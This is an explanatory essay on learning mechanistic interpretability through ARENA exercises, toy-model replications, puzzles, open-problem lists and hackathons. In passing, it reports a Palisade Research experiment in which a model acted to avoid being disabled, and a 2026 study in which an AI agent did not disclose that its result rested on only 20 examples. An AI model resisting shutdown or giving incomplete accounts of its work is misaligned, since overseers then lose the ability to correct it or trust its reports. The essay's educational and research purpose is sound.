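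TransformerLens saves a table of attention values for every head. Let $A_{i,j}$ be the share of its attention that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. The shares at each position add up to 1. The head's induction score is its average attention to the right place over the second copy:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}A_{i,\,i-(n-1)}$$

For example, a head with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 at positions 6 to 10 scores 0.84. A head that spreads its attention evenly over every position so far would score about 0.13. That would fall to about 0.014 with a sequence of 50 tokens, so a longer sequence makes real induction heads easier to distinguish.

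It is easy to get the offset wrong by one. A learner who measures attention $n$ places back will find duplicate-token heads instead and give a perfect induction head a score of zero, and the code will still run without an error. Measuring one place back finds previous-token heads. The correct values lie along a diagonal of the attention table, but the simplest code averages the whole diagonal, which includes one value from the end of the first copy, where "fork" at position 5 attends to "lamp" at position 1. That value has nothing to do with induction, though it hardly matters when the sequence is long.

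A high score shows where a head reads from, but not what it does with the information. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an independent guide to these exercises, treats attention patterns as clues, attribution as evidence of a head's contribution, and the weights as evidence of the mechanism. To show that the head copies what it reads, a learner has to check that it raises the logit of the attended token. Showing that it depends on a previous-token head requires checking that the earlier head's output matches what the later head looks for.

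The test also has no obvious threshold score for counting a head as an induction head. In *Observing and Validating Induction heads in SOLU-8l-old*, a short hackathon project, a learner applied the same test to an eight-layer model and compared the average scores with those of GPT-2 small. The write-up leaves open whether the method gives reproducible results. The random tokens also limit what the test can detect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes a second type of induction head, found in four open models, that copies the meaning of a whole word instead of its exact tokens and helps with tasks like translation. Random tokens rarely form meaningful words, so the ARENA test would probably miss many of these heads.

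Anthropic's earlier exercises, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, teach the same mechanism by having learners build it. Learners first write the weight matrices of small attention heads by hand, for example to copy four dimensions of a head's input into four other dimensions of its output, and then build an induction head. Someone who can do this understands why the mechanism works but still has to learn how to find it in a trained model, so doing both these exercises and ARENA's would be better than doing either alone.

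### Probing for truth

The linear probe exercises start by reproducing *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected simple true and false statements and asked whether a language model represents the difference as a direction in its activations.

The learner runs the statements through a model, saves the activation vector at one chosen token and layer, and plots the vectors along the two directions in which they vary most. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate clearly. The learner can then train a probe on one set of statements and test it on another. If the probe works only on the first set, it has probably learned something about those sentences rather than about truth.

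Marks and Tegmark's preferred probe, which they call mass-mean probing, is very simple. It takes the average activation for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

A more common method, logistic regression, finds the direction that best separates the two groups, which can give a different answer. Suppose a model has only two dimensions, and true statements add (1, 0) to the activation while false ones add (−1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as whether the statement mentions a city, adds (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often in both groups. The true statements end up at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the false ones at (0, 1) and (−2, −1).

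The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along (1, 0), which is the real truth direction. But this direction does not separate the groups perfectly, because one true point and one false point both have a first coordinate of 0. Logistic regression would choose (1, −1), which separates the groups by canceling out the unrelated feature. That direction classifies these points better, but it describes how the model represents truth less accurately.

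This matters in the last part of the replication, where the learner changes the activations. Adding the truth direction to a false statement's activation should make the model treat the statement as true, and subtracting it from a true statement's activation should make the model treat that statement as false. Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean directions affected the model's output more than directions from other probes did. *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes*, another independent guide, treats a successful intervention as stronger evidence than the probe alone.

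Model size also matters. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a co-author reported that among the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, truth probes generalised better to new statements in the larger ones. Smaller models seemed to represent more superficial properties of the text, so a learner who picks a very small model to save computing power may get high accuracy on one dataset from a probe that isn't detecting truth.

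The rest of the set covers work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on detecting deception with probes. Learners also try a type of probe from EleutherAI's *Attention Probes*. An ordinary probe needs a single vector, so to classify a whole passage, researchers usually average the tokens' activations or use only the last one. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token.

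### What guided exercises leave out

In the induction exercise, McDougall has already chosen the behaviour, the data and the measurement. The learner still has to understand why the offset is $n-1$ and write code that uses it, which are useful skills. But a researcher would first have to suspect that induction heads existed and think of repeating random tokens to find them, and then decide whether a head with a score of, say, 0.3 was a weak induction head or something else.

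*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former participant and teaching assistant, argues that small exercises with one right answer and a ready-made test, used throughout the course, remove the uncertainty and decision-making of real research. It proposes instead four one-week research projects for people who already know the content of the exercises. Another former participant agreed in the comments, saying that practice on specific problems had not done much to improve their later research. They thought the hard parts of research are asking good questions, designing experiments and developing a sense of what matters in the field. They still found the exercises on how transformers work, and some of those on interpretability, very valuable.

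Hindmarch accepted that research projects might teach people more if they had already done the exercises, but doubted that enough such people would apply, since so few get through the material alone. Another commenter thought that participants with only a week would feel lost unless the organisers gave them very specific projects with concrete goals. This seems right, but it weakens the proposal because the organisers would again be choosing the questions. Both sides acknowledged that it is hard to measure which format works better. Almost nobody in the discussion thought that learners could skip the basic material, and the dispute was over how much of it they need before starting their own research.

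Some of ARENA's newer exercises deal with ambiguous results. In the set on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrow bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general, learners get a failed experiment in steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They have to work out what went wrong inside the model and why. Another set examines a Palisade Research experiment in which a model took steps to avoid being disabled before it had finished its tasks. Learners test whether features of the experiment could provide a more innocent explanation, such as the model being confused.

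These exercises are a clear improvement on a sequence of experiments that always work, but they are still limited because the learner knows there is a problem to find, which a researcher often does not.

An exercise can also use data with no published results for students to check their plots against. In a course at Northeastern University, the Bau Lab teaches several of the same techniques, including mass-mean directions and induction head analysis. Students then apply them to a dataset of puns to see how a model represents puns and ordinary sentences. The teacher still chooses the topic and the tools.

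### Capstone projects

ARENA addresses the problem mainly through the capstone, a project at the end of the in-person course. O'Rourke and McDougall thought a successful project would show that participants understood the material well enough to work with it unsupervised, which pre-written exercises could not. In 2023, one group studied a network that had learned to solve mazes and tried to find what caused it to pursue the wrong goal in new situations. Another group used a method from earlier research to look for truth directions in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The second project is a small step beyond a guided exercise, which may be about right for someone doing research for the first time.

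O'Rourke and McDougall chose the examples that impressed them most, and the groups usually had experienced mentors, so the examples are weak evidence of what a typical participant could do alone. O'Rourke and McDougall also had no standard way to judge the projects. They planned to assess future ones on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality.

By 2026, the capstone lasted a week, during which participants also had careers talks and job applications. Some participants in the January course wanted more time for the capstone. The summer course kept it to one week but added a hackathon, which let participants run a second small project of their own. People studying online have to find their own research question and someone to critique their work, but the exercises don't prepare them to do either.

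### Too much material for a week

The course spent eight days on transformers and interpretability in 2023 but only five in 2026, even though McDougall had just added three sets of exercises that take a day or two each. Several participants in the summer course found the week too intense, and some said that they and others had finished only about half of the intended material. It was still the most popular week of the course.

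According to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, participants had too little time for the exercises even before the new material was added. The last three days of the week offered five or six large exercise sets, with only about six hours a day to work on them. Participants were advised to try two and return to their preferred set on Friday. Even with the shorter sets, they often had to skip some exercises or look at the solutions, which ARENA advised them to do when they ran out of time. That advice is reasonable, but someone who reads the solution to the induction exercise will learn that the offset is $n-1$ and may never make the mistake that would have taught them why.

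Around ten of the 26 summer participants also criticised the morning lectures, most often as rushed, while a similar number praised them. ARENA is considering afternoon drop-in sessions and individual appointments with teaching assistants on the hardest days. Participants suggested longer lectures, or reading the material beforehand and using the lecture for questions. None of these changes would shorten the exercises. A person studying alone has no timetable, however. After a short course in Oxford, deco decided to slow down rather than rush to match the pace of the in-person course.

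## Learning by replicating results on toy models

Toy models are small enough to train in minutes, so a learner can change one setting and retrain many times in an afternoon. They also make it easier to check an explanation without a mentor, because whoever designs the task knows the correct outputs. In some cases the designer also knows exactly which features the network had to store, which nobody knows for GPT-2 small.

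### Two features in one dimension

Researchers had suspected for some time that networks store more features than they have dimensions, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, knew of no clear demonstration. They made one by inventing a list of features, $x$, most of which are zero at any moment. They then trained a network to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions and recover it:

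$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out. The constants in $b$ shift the results, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training minimises the loss

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, meaning how much an error on that feature costs.

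The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension, so $h$ is a single number. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The network could store the features in opposite directions, with $W=[1,-1]$ and $b=0$. Then $h=x_1-x_2$, and the two outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. For example, inputs of 0.6 and 0 give outputs of 0.6 and 0. If both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, so inputs of 0.6 and 0.2 give outputs of 0.4 and 0. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the two outputs together contribute 1/3. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error is $p^2/3$.

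Alternatively, the network could store only the first feature and always guess the mean of the second, which is $p/2$. The first feature then comes back perfectly, and the expected error is the variance of the second, $p/3-p^2/4$. Sharing the dimension is better when

$$\frac{p^2}{3}<\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}, \quad\text{that is, when } p<\frac{4}{7}$$

| Probability that each feature is active | Error if both share the dimension | Error if the network stores only one |
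|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.8 | 0.2133 | 0.1067 |

At 0.1, the features collide in 1% of examples, and sharing has about a ninth of the error. At 0.8, they collide in 64% of examples, and sharing has twice the error.

The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, a first feature of 0.6 would also produce an output of −0.6 for the second. The same weights would give twice the error of storing one feature, for any $p$ and even with the best constants in $b$, and no other weights would beat storing one feature.

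The threshold also depends on the features' importance. If an error on the second feature is weighted only a tenth as much, the same calculation lowers the threshold from 4/7 to 0.16, so the network should store a minor feature only if collisions are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity. Each time, the network ignored the extra feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. The paper leaves the loss formulas to a linked notebook, so a learner can derive them first and check afterwards. Trained networks may use weights other than 1 and −1 or a nonzero constant, so their boundary may not fall exactly at 4/7. Learners also have to watch the notation, because the paper gives sparsity as the probability that a feature is zero, or $1-p$.

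With five features in two dimensions, the results are easy to see on a plot. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon. Anthropic's Colab notebook reproduces these plots. Elhage and colleagues warned that such neat geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy model, and that it was very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks.

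### Training a sparse autoencoder on known features

When a network stores five features in two dimensions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the five features from the two numbers. The pentagon is a good place to try one because the learner already knows which features it should find. McDougall's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* presents ARENA exercises that go from building the toy model to training an SAE on it. He began by working through Anthropic's notebook, and his earliest version of the exercises was little more than the notebook's code with a few lines removed.

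A standard SAE takes the toy model's hidden vector $h$, computes a list of values $z$ called latents, and uses them to rebuild $h$:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Its loss has two parts:

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activation of the SAE's latents, which pushes the SAE to use few of them at a time.

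Training for accurate reconstruction alone would not recover the features. Suppose one feature in the pentagon points right and the next is 72 degrees round from it. When only that second feature is active, with strength 1, the hidden vector is about (0.31, 0.95). An SAE whose latents point right, up, left and down can rebuild this perfectly with 0.31 of "right" and 0.95 of "up", for a penalty of $1.26\lambda$. An SAE with a latent along the feature's own direction also rebuilds it perfectly, but its penalty is only $\lambda$. The penalty is therefore lower when the latents match the true features. This works only if the learner fixes the length of each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, because otherwise the SAE can avoid the penalty by shrinking its latent activations and lengthening the columns.

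The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strength. For a single active feature of strength $a$, the loss is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda=0.2$ the SAE's estimate for a feature of strength 1 is 0.9. Researchers have since designed SAEs to reduce this bias.

The learner judges success by comparing the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with the columns of the toy model's $W$. Each true feature should have a latent that points the same way and is active when the feature is. A common failure is a dead latent, which never activates and so gets no training signal. Learners fix this with resampling, which gives dead latents new starting weights during training. In McDougall's animation of the finished exercise, every copy of the SAE ends up representing all five features.

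The exercise is an easy test, however, because the learner knows there are five features and can supply enough latents, and McDougall made all the features equally important. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) used a harder test, a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features and SAEs with only 4,096 latents. The SAEs were deliberately too small because an SAE trained on a real language model will almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features. With so few latents, even a decoder trained on the true feature values scored only about 0.87 on one measure of agreement with the true features. A learner can see a small version of the same problem by giving the pentagon's SAE three latents instead of five.

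### Addition on a circle

The learner decides what the features are in the SAE exercise, but in modular addition they know only what the network should output and have to discover how it computes that output.

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The model had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

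The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

To find out what the network had learned, Nanda examined its weights. He found that it places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by combining their angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The embedding, which is the table that turns tokens into vectors, converts the number $a$ into $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

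$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

For every possible answer $c$, the final matrices turn these into a logit made of terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. Wrapping needs no separate step, because 120 steps around a circle of 113 end at the same place as 7.

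One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin between right and wrong answers would be tiny. At $k=14$, the wave repeats about every eight numbers, so an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right one scores 1. The paper's main network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 only about 1.4, because two of the other waves are well below zero there.

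### The evidence a replicator has to reproduce

The paper comes with an annotated Colab notebook and saved copies of the model. A learner can easily train a network that groks and plot the jump in accuracy, but that plot doesn't show which method the network uses to add numbers. To replicate the paper's explanation, the learner has to reproduce the evidence that the network uses trigonometry. Much of that evidence relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves.

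| What the learner checks | What Nanda and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Waves in the embedding | Only 6 of 56 frequencies have a noticeable size, and later parts of the model make significant use of 5 |
| Waves of the sum in the MLP's output | In each of the ten directions that the final matrices read, one wave of $a+b$ explains over 90% of the variation |
| Single neurons | For 433 of the 512, a simple formula using one frequency explains over 85% of the variation |
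| Removing one of the five frequencies from the logits | The loss rises sharply |
| Removing everything except the five frequencies | The loss falls by 70% |

The last result is the most convincing. A simplified copy of a model usually does slightly worse than the original, because the explanation has left something out. Here the copy does better, which suggests that the parts left out were noise. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed only the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

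A learner who trains a network from a new random start should look for a small set of frequencies that appears throughout the model, without expecting the same five numbers, and then repeat the removals with that set.

Nanda and colleagues explained the delay by applying the same tests to copies of the network saved during training. For their "excluded loss", they removed the five frequencies and measured the network's loss on the training pairs. A network that has only memorised answers barely needs those frequencies. For about the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about 9,400, the excluded loss rose while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed poor. The network was already relying on the circle, but the memorised answers still interfered. Between 9,400 and 14,000, it shed the memorised answers, and accuracy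 on unseen pairs jumped.

Weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, pushes the network to discard the memorised table because the circle needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, these networks didn't grok. With enough training data, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together, without a delay. A learner can test each claim by changing one number in the training code.

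### Later accounts of the same task

Other researchers soon trained networks that also add numbers on a circle, but do so by averaging the two numbers' positions and working from the midpoint. This method is nicknamed the "pizza", and Nanda's is nicknamed the "clock". So if someone trains a slightly different network and finds that the trigonometric identities fit badly, they may not have made a mistake.

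*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from certain remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons sharing a frequency narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. One group in a pizza network that adds modulo 59 has frequency 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.9, a neuron in that group that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. In Nanda's network, neurons with frequency 14 respond similarly to numbers eight apart.

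This doesn't make the trigonometric account wrong for the network Nanda studied, but it leaves open how much detail an explanation should include. The clock and the pizza differ at the level of individual neurons but are the same at the level of remainders, so a replicator has to decide which level they are claiming to explain.

Small changes to a task or an architecture can also produce a different algorithm. In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained models to count how often each item occurs in a sequence. Some models compared the items with each other, while others checked them against a memorised inventory. Which method a model could learn depended on details such as its type of attention and how much it could memorise. The circle depends on each token always standing for the same number. Transformers trained on algebra problems whose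 symbols change meaning between prompts develop symbolic methods instead. Nanda guessed early on that none of the trigonometry would carry over to other problems, and advised learners to take away his general approach.

### Monthly challenges

Learners replicating a result know in advance what they should find. In monthly challenges they don't, though the model is still small and the task known. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) collects five challenges that McDougall set to accompany ARENA's interpretability chapter. The models find the first character that has appeared only once so far, add numbers, sort a list, track the sign of a running total, and decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed amount. An earlier challenge, from July 2023, used a model that recognised palindromes. McDougall wanted people to practise standard tools such as attention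 patterns and direct logit attribution, and did not expect new discoveries. He published his own solution after each deadline and named the best entries.

The August model had two layers with three heads each. According to McDougall's solution, its second-layer heads divide the alphabet between them, with one handling the letters a and c and the other two handling four letters each. McDougall thought the model could have learned many better algorithms. Learners who start by asking how they would solve the task themselves may therefore have to abandon their answer. McDougall was also surprised by one of the solutions he received. Dan Wilhelm, who sent in the best solution to the running-total problem, showed that that problem's model could reach 100% accuracy without its MLPs, though with a higher loss.

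*Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* uses McDougall's palindrome model for a stricter test. One attention head is missing, and the solver has to set its weights by hand so that the model works again. This test is harder to pass with a plausible but vague explanation, because such an explanation doesn't specify what the weights should be.

In 2026 the Bau Lab revived the idea as *Mech Interp Puzzles*, crediting McDougall. Each puzzle comes with trained weights and a starter Colab notebook. The April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), offered two models that find the largest number in a list. In the easier one, each number from 0 to 9 is a single token, and in the harder one, the model has to assemble two-digit numbers from their digits. Entrants submit a clean notebook that explains the algorithm, which also gives them practice in writing up results. The lab took a summer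 break after the May puzzle and planned to return in September.

The task in the May puzzle, the Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), is to explain how a model counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten. For "b a a f c b a c c b", the answer is 4. The model has two layers of four attention heads, no MLPs and 9,600 parameters. It has no information about position except that each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

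*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* gives one entrant's solution. The second layer has four heads. One counts b, one counts f, one counts a, d, g and h, and one counts c, e, i and j. In the example, each head finds one of its letters and adds 1.

The head for b is the easiest to follow. It attends to b if there is one and otherwise to the marker at the start of the sequence. Copying from b instead of the marker raises the predicted count by one. When b appears three times, the count still rises by only one, because the three copies share the attention a single copy would have received.

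The four letters c, e, i and j raise the predicted count indirectly. The last head normally attends to the start marker, which lowers the count. Each of the four letters that is present cancels part of this head's query, so its attention score for the marker falls from 19.2 with none of them to 3.6 with all four. As the head attends less to the marker, the predicted count rises by about one per letter.

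To test the division into groups, the entrant replaced each second-layer head's output with its average. Accuracy fell to 0% on sequences containing that head's letters and stayed at 100% on sequences without them, which is strong evidence for which head handles which letters. For the group a, d, g and h, the explanation is that first-layer heads pass a record of these letters forward, so the last suitable position should hold the full record. Forcing the counting head to read from that position gave perfect accuracy, while forcing it to read from the first suitable position gave 0.2%.

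### From toy models to language models

Tools and concepts are the most likely to transfer from toy models to larger ones. TransformerLens uses the same commands for a two-layer puzzle and for GPT-2 small, so someone who has solved a few puzzles already knows how to save activations, read attention patterns and replace a head's output. Some findings also transfer. Induction heads were first found in two-layer models, and by late 2022 Nanda had seen them in every model he had looked at. Knowing about them helped researchers explain the indirect object circuit. The toy model of superposition gave researchers a reason to try SAEs on language models, where they found many interpretable features.

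Specific algorithms and full explanations have carried over less well to larger models. Nanda and colleagues noted that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits, that their own analysis required much manual work, and that their progress measures apply only to one task in small networks. The entrant in the counting puzzle could assign a role to every second-layer head, but the indirect object circuit found in GPT-2 small is probably incomplete. A learner used to toy models may expect an explanation to account for nearly everything, and so give up on a language model too early or claim to have explained more than they have.

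People also tend to choose toy tasks with neat solutions. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper set two challenges meant to avoid this. He supplied trained networks, and solvers had to find both the function that had produced the training labels and the mechanism inside the network. For his small transformer, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes how the network assigns labels but does not find the function. The solvers argued that the network had never really learned the function, so analysing the network would not recover it. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper accepted that they had made a strong case, including for their claim that the embeddings did almost all of the computation. He still did not count the challenge as solved as he had set it, and he wanted to know why the network's mistakes clustered near curved boundaries.

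*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* analysed the same transformer differently. It reports an initial suspicion that the earlier solution was mostly wrong, and later uncertainty about whether part of it was. Casper knew the labelling function exactly, but that did not settle what the network was doing. The advantage of toy models is therefore smaller than it looks. The designer knows the right outputs, and in the superposition model the right features too, but for an algorithmic task researchers still have to argue for the mechanism with the same kinds of evidence as in a language model, although that evidence is much easier to collect.

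Nanda has suggested testing transfer directly by training a tiny model on a stripped-down version of indirect object identification and comparing its algorithm with the circuit in GPT-2 small. A match would be a good reason to trust toy models of other behaviours.

The evidence about learners is anecdotal. One learner followed Nanda's tutorial on indirect object identification, then loaded a one-layer language model to explore. They told him they felt a bit lost, because the tutorial had given them a specific benchmark and now they didn't know what the model could do. Nanda advised looking through a lot of text, finding something the model predicts well, and turning it into a task with a clear right answer. Toy models don't give practice at finding a task, because the designer has to choose it before training the model.

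## Open-problem lists and hackathons with starter code

Someone who has finished a tutorial and a few puzzles still has to find an unanswered question that they have some chance of answering. Nanda began the sequence *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022 to make this easier. It consists of a guide to the basic skills, an introduction and nine posts of problems. He wrote it mainly for people new to the field and chose problems he thought they could most easily make progress on. He left out many directions he considered important but less concrete.

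### Grades and categories

Nanda gave each problem a letter for its difficulty.

| Grade | What Nanda expected | Entries |
|---|---|---:|
| A | A good first problem, taking a few days to two weeks once the learner has some basic skills | 64 |
| B | Within a beginner's reach, but a substantial project that probably takes several weeks or more | 169 |
| C | Harder or vaguer, perhaps two to three months' work for an intern, and not recommended as a first project | 91 |
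| D | Ambitious, with only a rough idea of how to begin | 15 |

The counts come from Kunvar's searchable copy of the list, which has 339 numbered entries, more than the title states. The counts are approximate because Nanda often gave a range of grades, while the copy has only one letter for each problem. He called the grades very rough guesses, especially the time estimates.

The problems about indirect object identification show what makes one problem harder than another. In an A problem, the learner checks whether the circuit from GPT-2 small also appears in similar models trained at Stanford, using the same behaviour and code. In a B problem, the learner studies GPT-Neo, a model of about the same size that seems to do the task through its MLPs, so knowing the original circuit helps less. One C problem is to find out when backup heads take over from a missing name mover, and whether dropout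 causes this, as Wang and colleagues suspected.

Nanda turned part of that last question into a B problem. GPT-Neo is a model trained without dropout, so a learner can look for backup heads there. Finding them would show that a model can develop backup heads without dropout. A negative result would be weaker evidence that dropout causes them, because GPT-Neo differs from GPT-2 small in other ways. The problem is a good size for a beginner, who knows what to measure and what each result would mean.

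The nine categories cover most of what the field was working on at the time.

| Category | Entries | An example and its grade |
|---|---:|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | Find a neuron that helps predict "sundae" after "ice cream" (B) |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | Explain how a model turns a name into an email address (B) |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | Explain how a small model sorts a list of fixed length (A) |
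| Superposition | 45 | Replace the ReLU in the toy model of superposition with a smoother function (A) |
| Training dynamics | 38 | Predict when a network will grok (C) |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | Find cases where deleting part of a model gives a misleading result (A) |
| Image models | 18 | Test whether activation patching works on Inception (B) |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Interpret a small model that moves around a grid (B) |
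| Learned features in language models | 63 | Find neurons that distinguish the two meanings of "bat" (A) |

Each post also explains why Nanda cares about the area, gives practical advice and links to papers and tools. For reinforcement learning, *200 COP in MI* recommends training the smallest model that works and thinking beforehand about what algorithm it might learn. If the model could succeed by memorising a fixed series of steps, the task is probably too simple to be interesting. The advice is less reliable in some categories than in others. Nanda warned readers that reinforcement learning was outside his expertise and that his views on it were fairly uninformed.

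Nanda also tried to correct two mistakes. Some newcomers think they must master a long list of skills before they try any research, while others expect research to be easy and conclude that they are unsuited to it when they get stuck. He told them that a failed project is still a success if they learn a lot from it. He could not mentor everyone who used the list, so he suggested they approach junior researchers such as PhD students.

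### Counting the problems people took up

Jay Bailey made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* while reading the sequence, because he wanted to see all the problems in one place and sort them by difficulty. One column lists finished work on each problem, and another lists people who are working on it or would like to. Readers comment with their name and the date, and Bailey adds them. This helps beginners find collaborators and reduces the risk that two of them unknowingly work on the same problem. Those who signed up include a student planning a bachelor's thesis and someone doing a project for an introductory AI safety course.

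The first 98 problems in a September 2025 copy of the spreadsheet cover three categories and the start of a fourth. The spreadsheet clearly lists existing work for 17 of them (17%), or 20 (20%) if three ambiguous entries count. It lists existing work for at least 9 of the 33 algorithmic problems but for none of the 23 on toy language models.

This is a poor measure of how much research the list inspired. Some entries are only related work, such as a paper that a contributor linked because it "may tackle" a problem about training one model on several tasks. Another entry is a partial solution, and a single explanation of how transformers add numbers appears under two problems. Nobody checked the quality of the work either.

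The count is also incomplete, because a result appears only if somebody told Bailey about it, and people who tried a problem and gave up left at most a name. Manual editing seems to have caused errors too. The row for problem 3.3 has lost its description, which was about modular addition, and contains links to work on finding the largest number in a list. There could therefore have been many more attempts than the count suggests, and the list could have led to far fewer results.

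### Three problems and what became of them

Problem 2.4 is about acronyms. Given "The Acrobatic Circus Group (ACG) and the Ringmaster Friendship Union (", a model should continue with "RFU". Nanda rated the problem's difficulty B. Someone signed up for it in July 2023, but the spreadsheet lists no finished work. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo nevertheless published a circuit for predicting acronyms in GPT-2 at a 2024 conference. Their task is harder than indirect object identification in that the model has to predict several tokens in a row.

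By 2026, this former open problem was a replication exercise for AI agents. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had one agent work on the acronym task and another check the result. The first agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, and the second got 0.72. The first agent did not disclose that it had used only 20 examples, and the human reviewer did not notice. A human beginner could easily make the same mistake.

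Problem 2.2 is to explain how a model continues common sequences. *One is 1*, a hackathon project by L, Nanda and colleagues, compared digits, number words and months in GPT-2 small and found preliminary evidence that these sequences share activation patterns. A note in Kunvar's copy, apparently by the hackathon entrant, lists head L9H1 as one of the shared components and describes the work as rushed and crude. The entrant clearly knew about the list but may not have got the idea from it. Bailey's spreadsheet also links to a post on how GPT-2 small handles time, and to a later paper that continued that work on heads that output the next item in a sequence.

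Problem 8.8 suggests applying circuit analysis to a decision transformer, which chooses actions given a target reward. Joseph Bloom did this in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, but he says he started the project for his ARENA capstone at Paul Colognese's suggestion.

These cases make it hard to credit the list with a result just because the topics match. Nanda collected questions that many people in a small field were already discussing, so some would have been answered without the list. The list probably made the most difference to people who had no colleague to suggest a project.

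### A weekend, a notebook and a judge

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons called Alignment Jams, in which participants use existing notebooks and tools to do a small research project. They submit a short report, usually with their code, and a judge comments on it. The January 2023 event took place online and at 11 sites, and participants submitted 15 projects on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda made the final judging decisions, and the top projects shared $2,200.

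The short deadline forces people to choose a narrow question and write up whatever they find. An entry by Mathwin at one of these hackathons was a short report and a notebook on indirect object identification in one of the Stanford models, the same subject as the A problem above. Starter code makes projects like this possible by leaving most of the weekend for the experiment.

The main advantage of a hackathon over a list of problems is the judge's comments. In January, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo studied how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word it has not yet produced. They patched activations between sentences about picking fruit from an apple tree and a lemon tree, and found a single neuron crucial for predicting "an". Nanda thought the patching was convincing and the other evidence weaker. He also pointed out that they had reversed the neuron's sign when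 they meant to delete it, which was more likely to break something. Miller and Neo later published the project as a post.

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose a pronoun in sentences like "Lina is a great friend, isn't", where the answer is "she". This is problem 2.12 on Nanda's list, published weeks earlier, so they may well have found it there. In their abstract, they credit Nanda's exploratory notebook and Arthur Conmy's ACDC, a program that finds circuits automatically.

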